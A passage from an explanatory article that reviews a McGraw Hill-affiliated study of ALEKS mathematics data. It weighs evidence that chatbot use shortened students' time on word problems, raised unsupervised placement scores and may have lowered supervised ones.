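The time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter (β = −0.0284). Over 11 quarters this compounds to about 27%, so a problem that would otherwise have taken ten minutes took a little over seven. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. This pattern is consistent with AI use, since older students do more of their work unsupervised, but the researchers did not observe AI use directly.

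The design depends on the assumption that, without chatbots, times on the two kinds of problem would have moved in parallel. They had not quite done so beforehand in college and high-school courses, where times on word problems had been rising slightly relative to those on graph problems, the opposite of what happened later. Adjusting for this earlier trend increases the fall in college to about 36%.

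### Opposite results with and without supervision

Spending less time does not necessarily mean learning less, so Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with a different ALEKS product, a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take it under supervision (proctoring) in a testing centre and others take it at home. The researchers again compared word problems with graph problems, separately for each setting.

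| Change in word problems relative to graph problems, over 11 quarters | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | −12% | About 0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If 60% of students would otherwise have solved a word problem, the odds are 1.5. A 25% fall in the odds, to about 1.13, means 53% solve it, and an 85% rise, to about 2.8, means 74% do. In this example, the same change in technology raises the share of students who solve the problem by 14 percentage points in unsupervised work and lowers it by 7 points in supervised work.

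The pattern resembles a reversal, but the comparison differs from the Turkish one. The higher scores come from an unsupervised test rather than from practice, and the comparison is with problems for which AI was less useful, not with students who had no AI. The supervised result corresponds to the lower exam scores in a reversal. The unsupervised result mainly shows that students could get help during the test.

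The estimated change in correct answers is based on much less data than the estimated change in time. ALEKS chooses most test questions according to how a student is doing, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that the system assigns regardless of performance. This left only 6,698 supervised answers and 3,223 unsupervised ones. For supervised answers, the 95% interval runs from a 44% fall in the odds of a correct answer to a 2% fall, so the true effect could be very small.

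Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains why the supervised and unsupervised results moved in opposite directions. A curriculum change, for instance, should have moved both the same way. But as with the Chinese pupils, the two results could have different causes. Chatbots almost certainly explain the unsupervised gain, while the supervised loss could come from something else that made word problems harder for recent students, such as weaker reading after pandemic school closures.

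The data can't easily exclude this. The records of correct answers start only in the summer of 2020, so nearly all the quarters before ChatGPT fall in or just after the pandemic. The two kinds of problem showed no significant difference in trend over those quarters. But the supervised answers cover 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that supervised students did not slow down on word problems, as they might have if they were finding the text harder to read.

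Even if AI caused the loss, the cause may have been chatbot use on the placement test rather than copied practice. New students usually take the test at home, practise on the platform and then take it again, and the analysis concentrates on the second attempt. A student who used a chatbot on her first attempt would seem to have mastered word problems already. The platform could then give her less practice on them, and she would do worse under supervision even if she had copied nothing while practising. Rismanchian and colleagues recognize the general problem that an adaptive system relies on answers being the student's own.

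The researchers, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, also point out that their evidence on study time comes from different students than their evidence on learning. The records show that students in ALEKS courses hurried through word problems, and that students taking the supervised placement test got more of them wrong. Linking the two would require data on the same students' practice, their later supervised test results and when they used AI.
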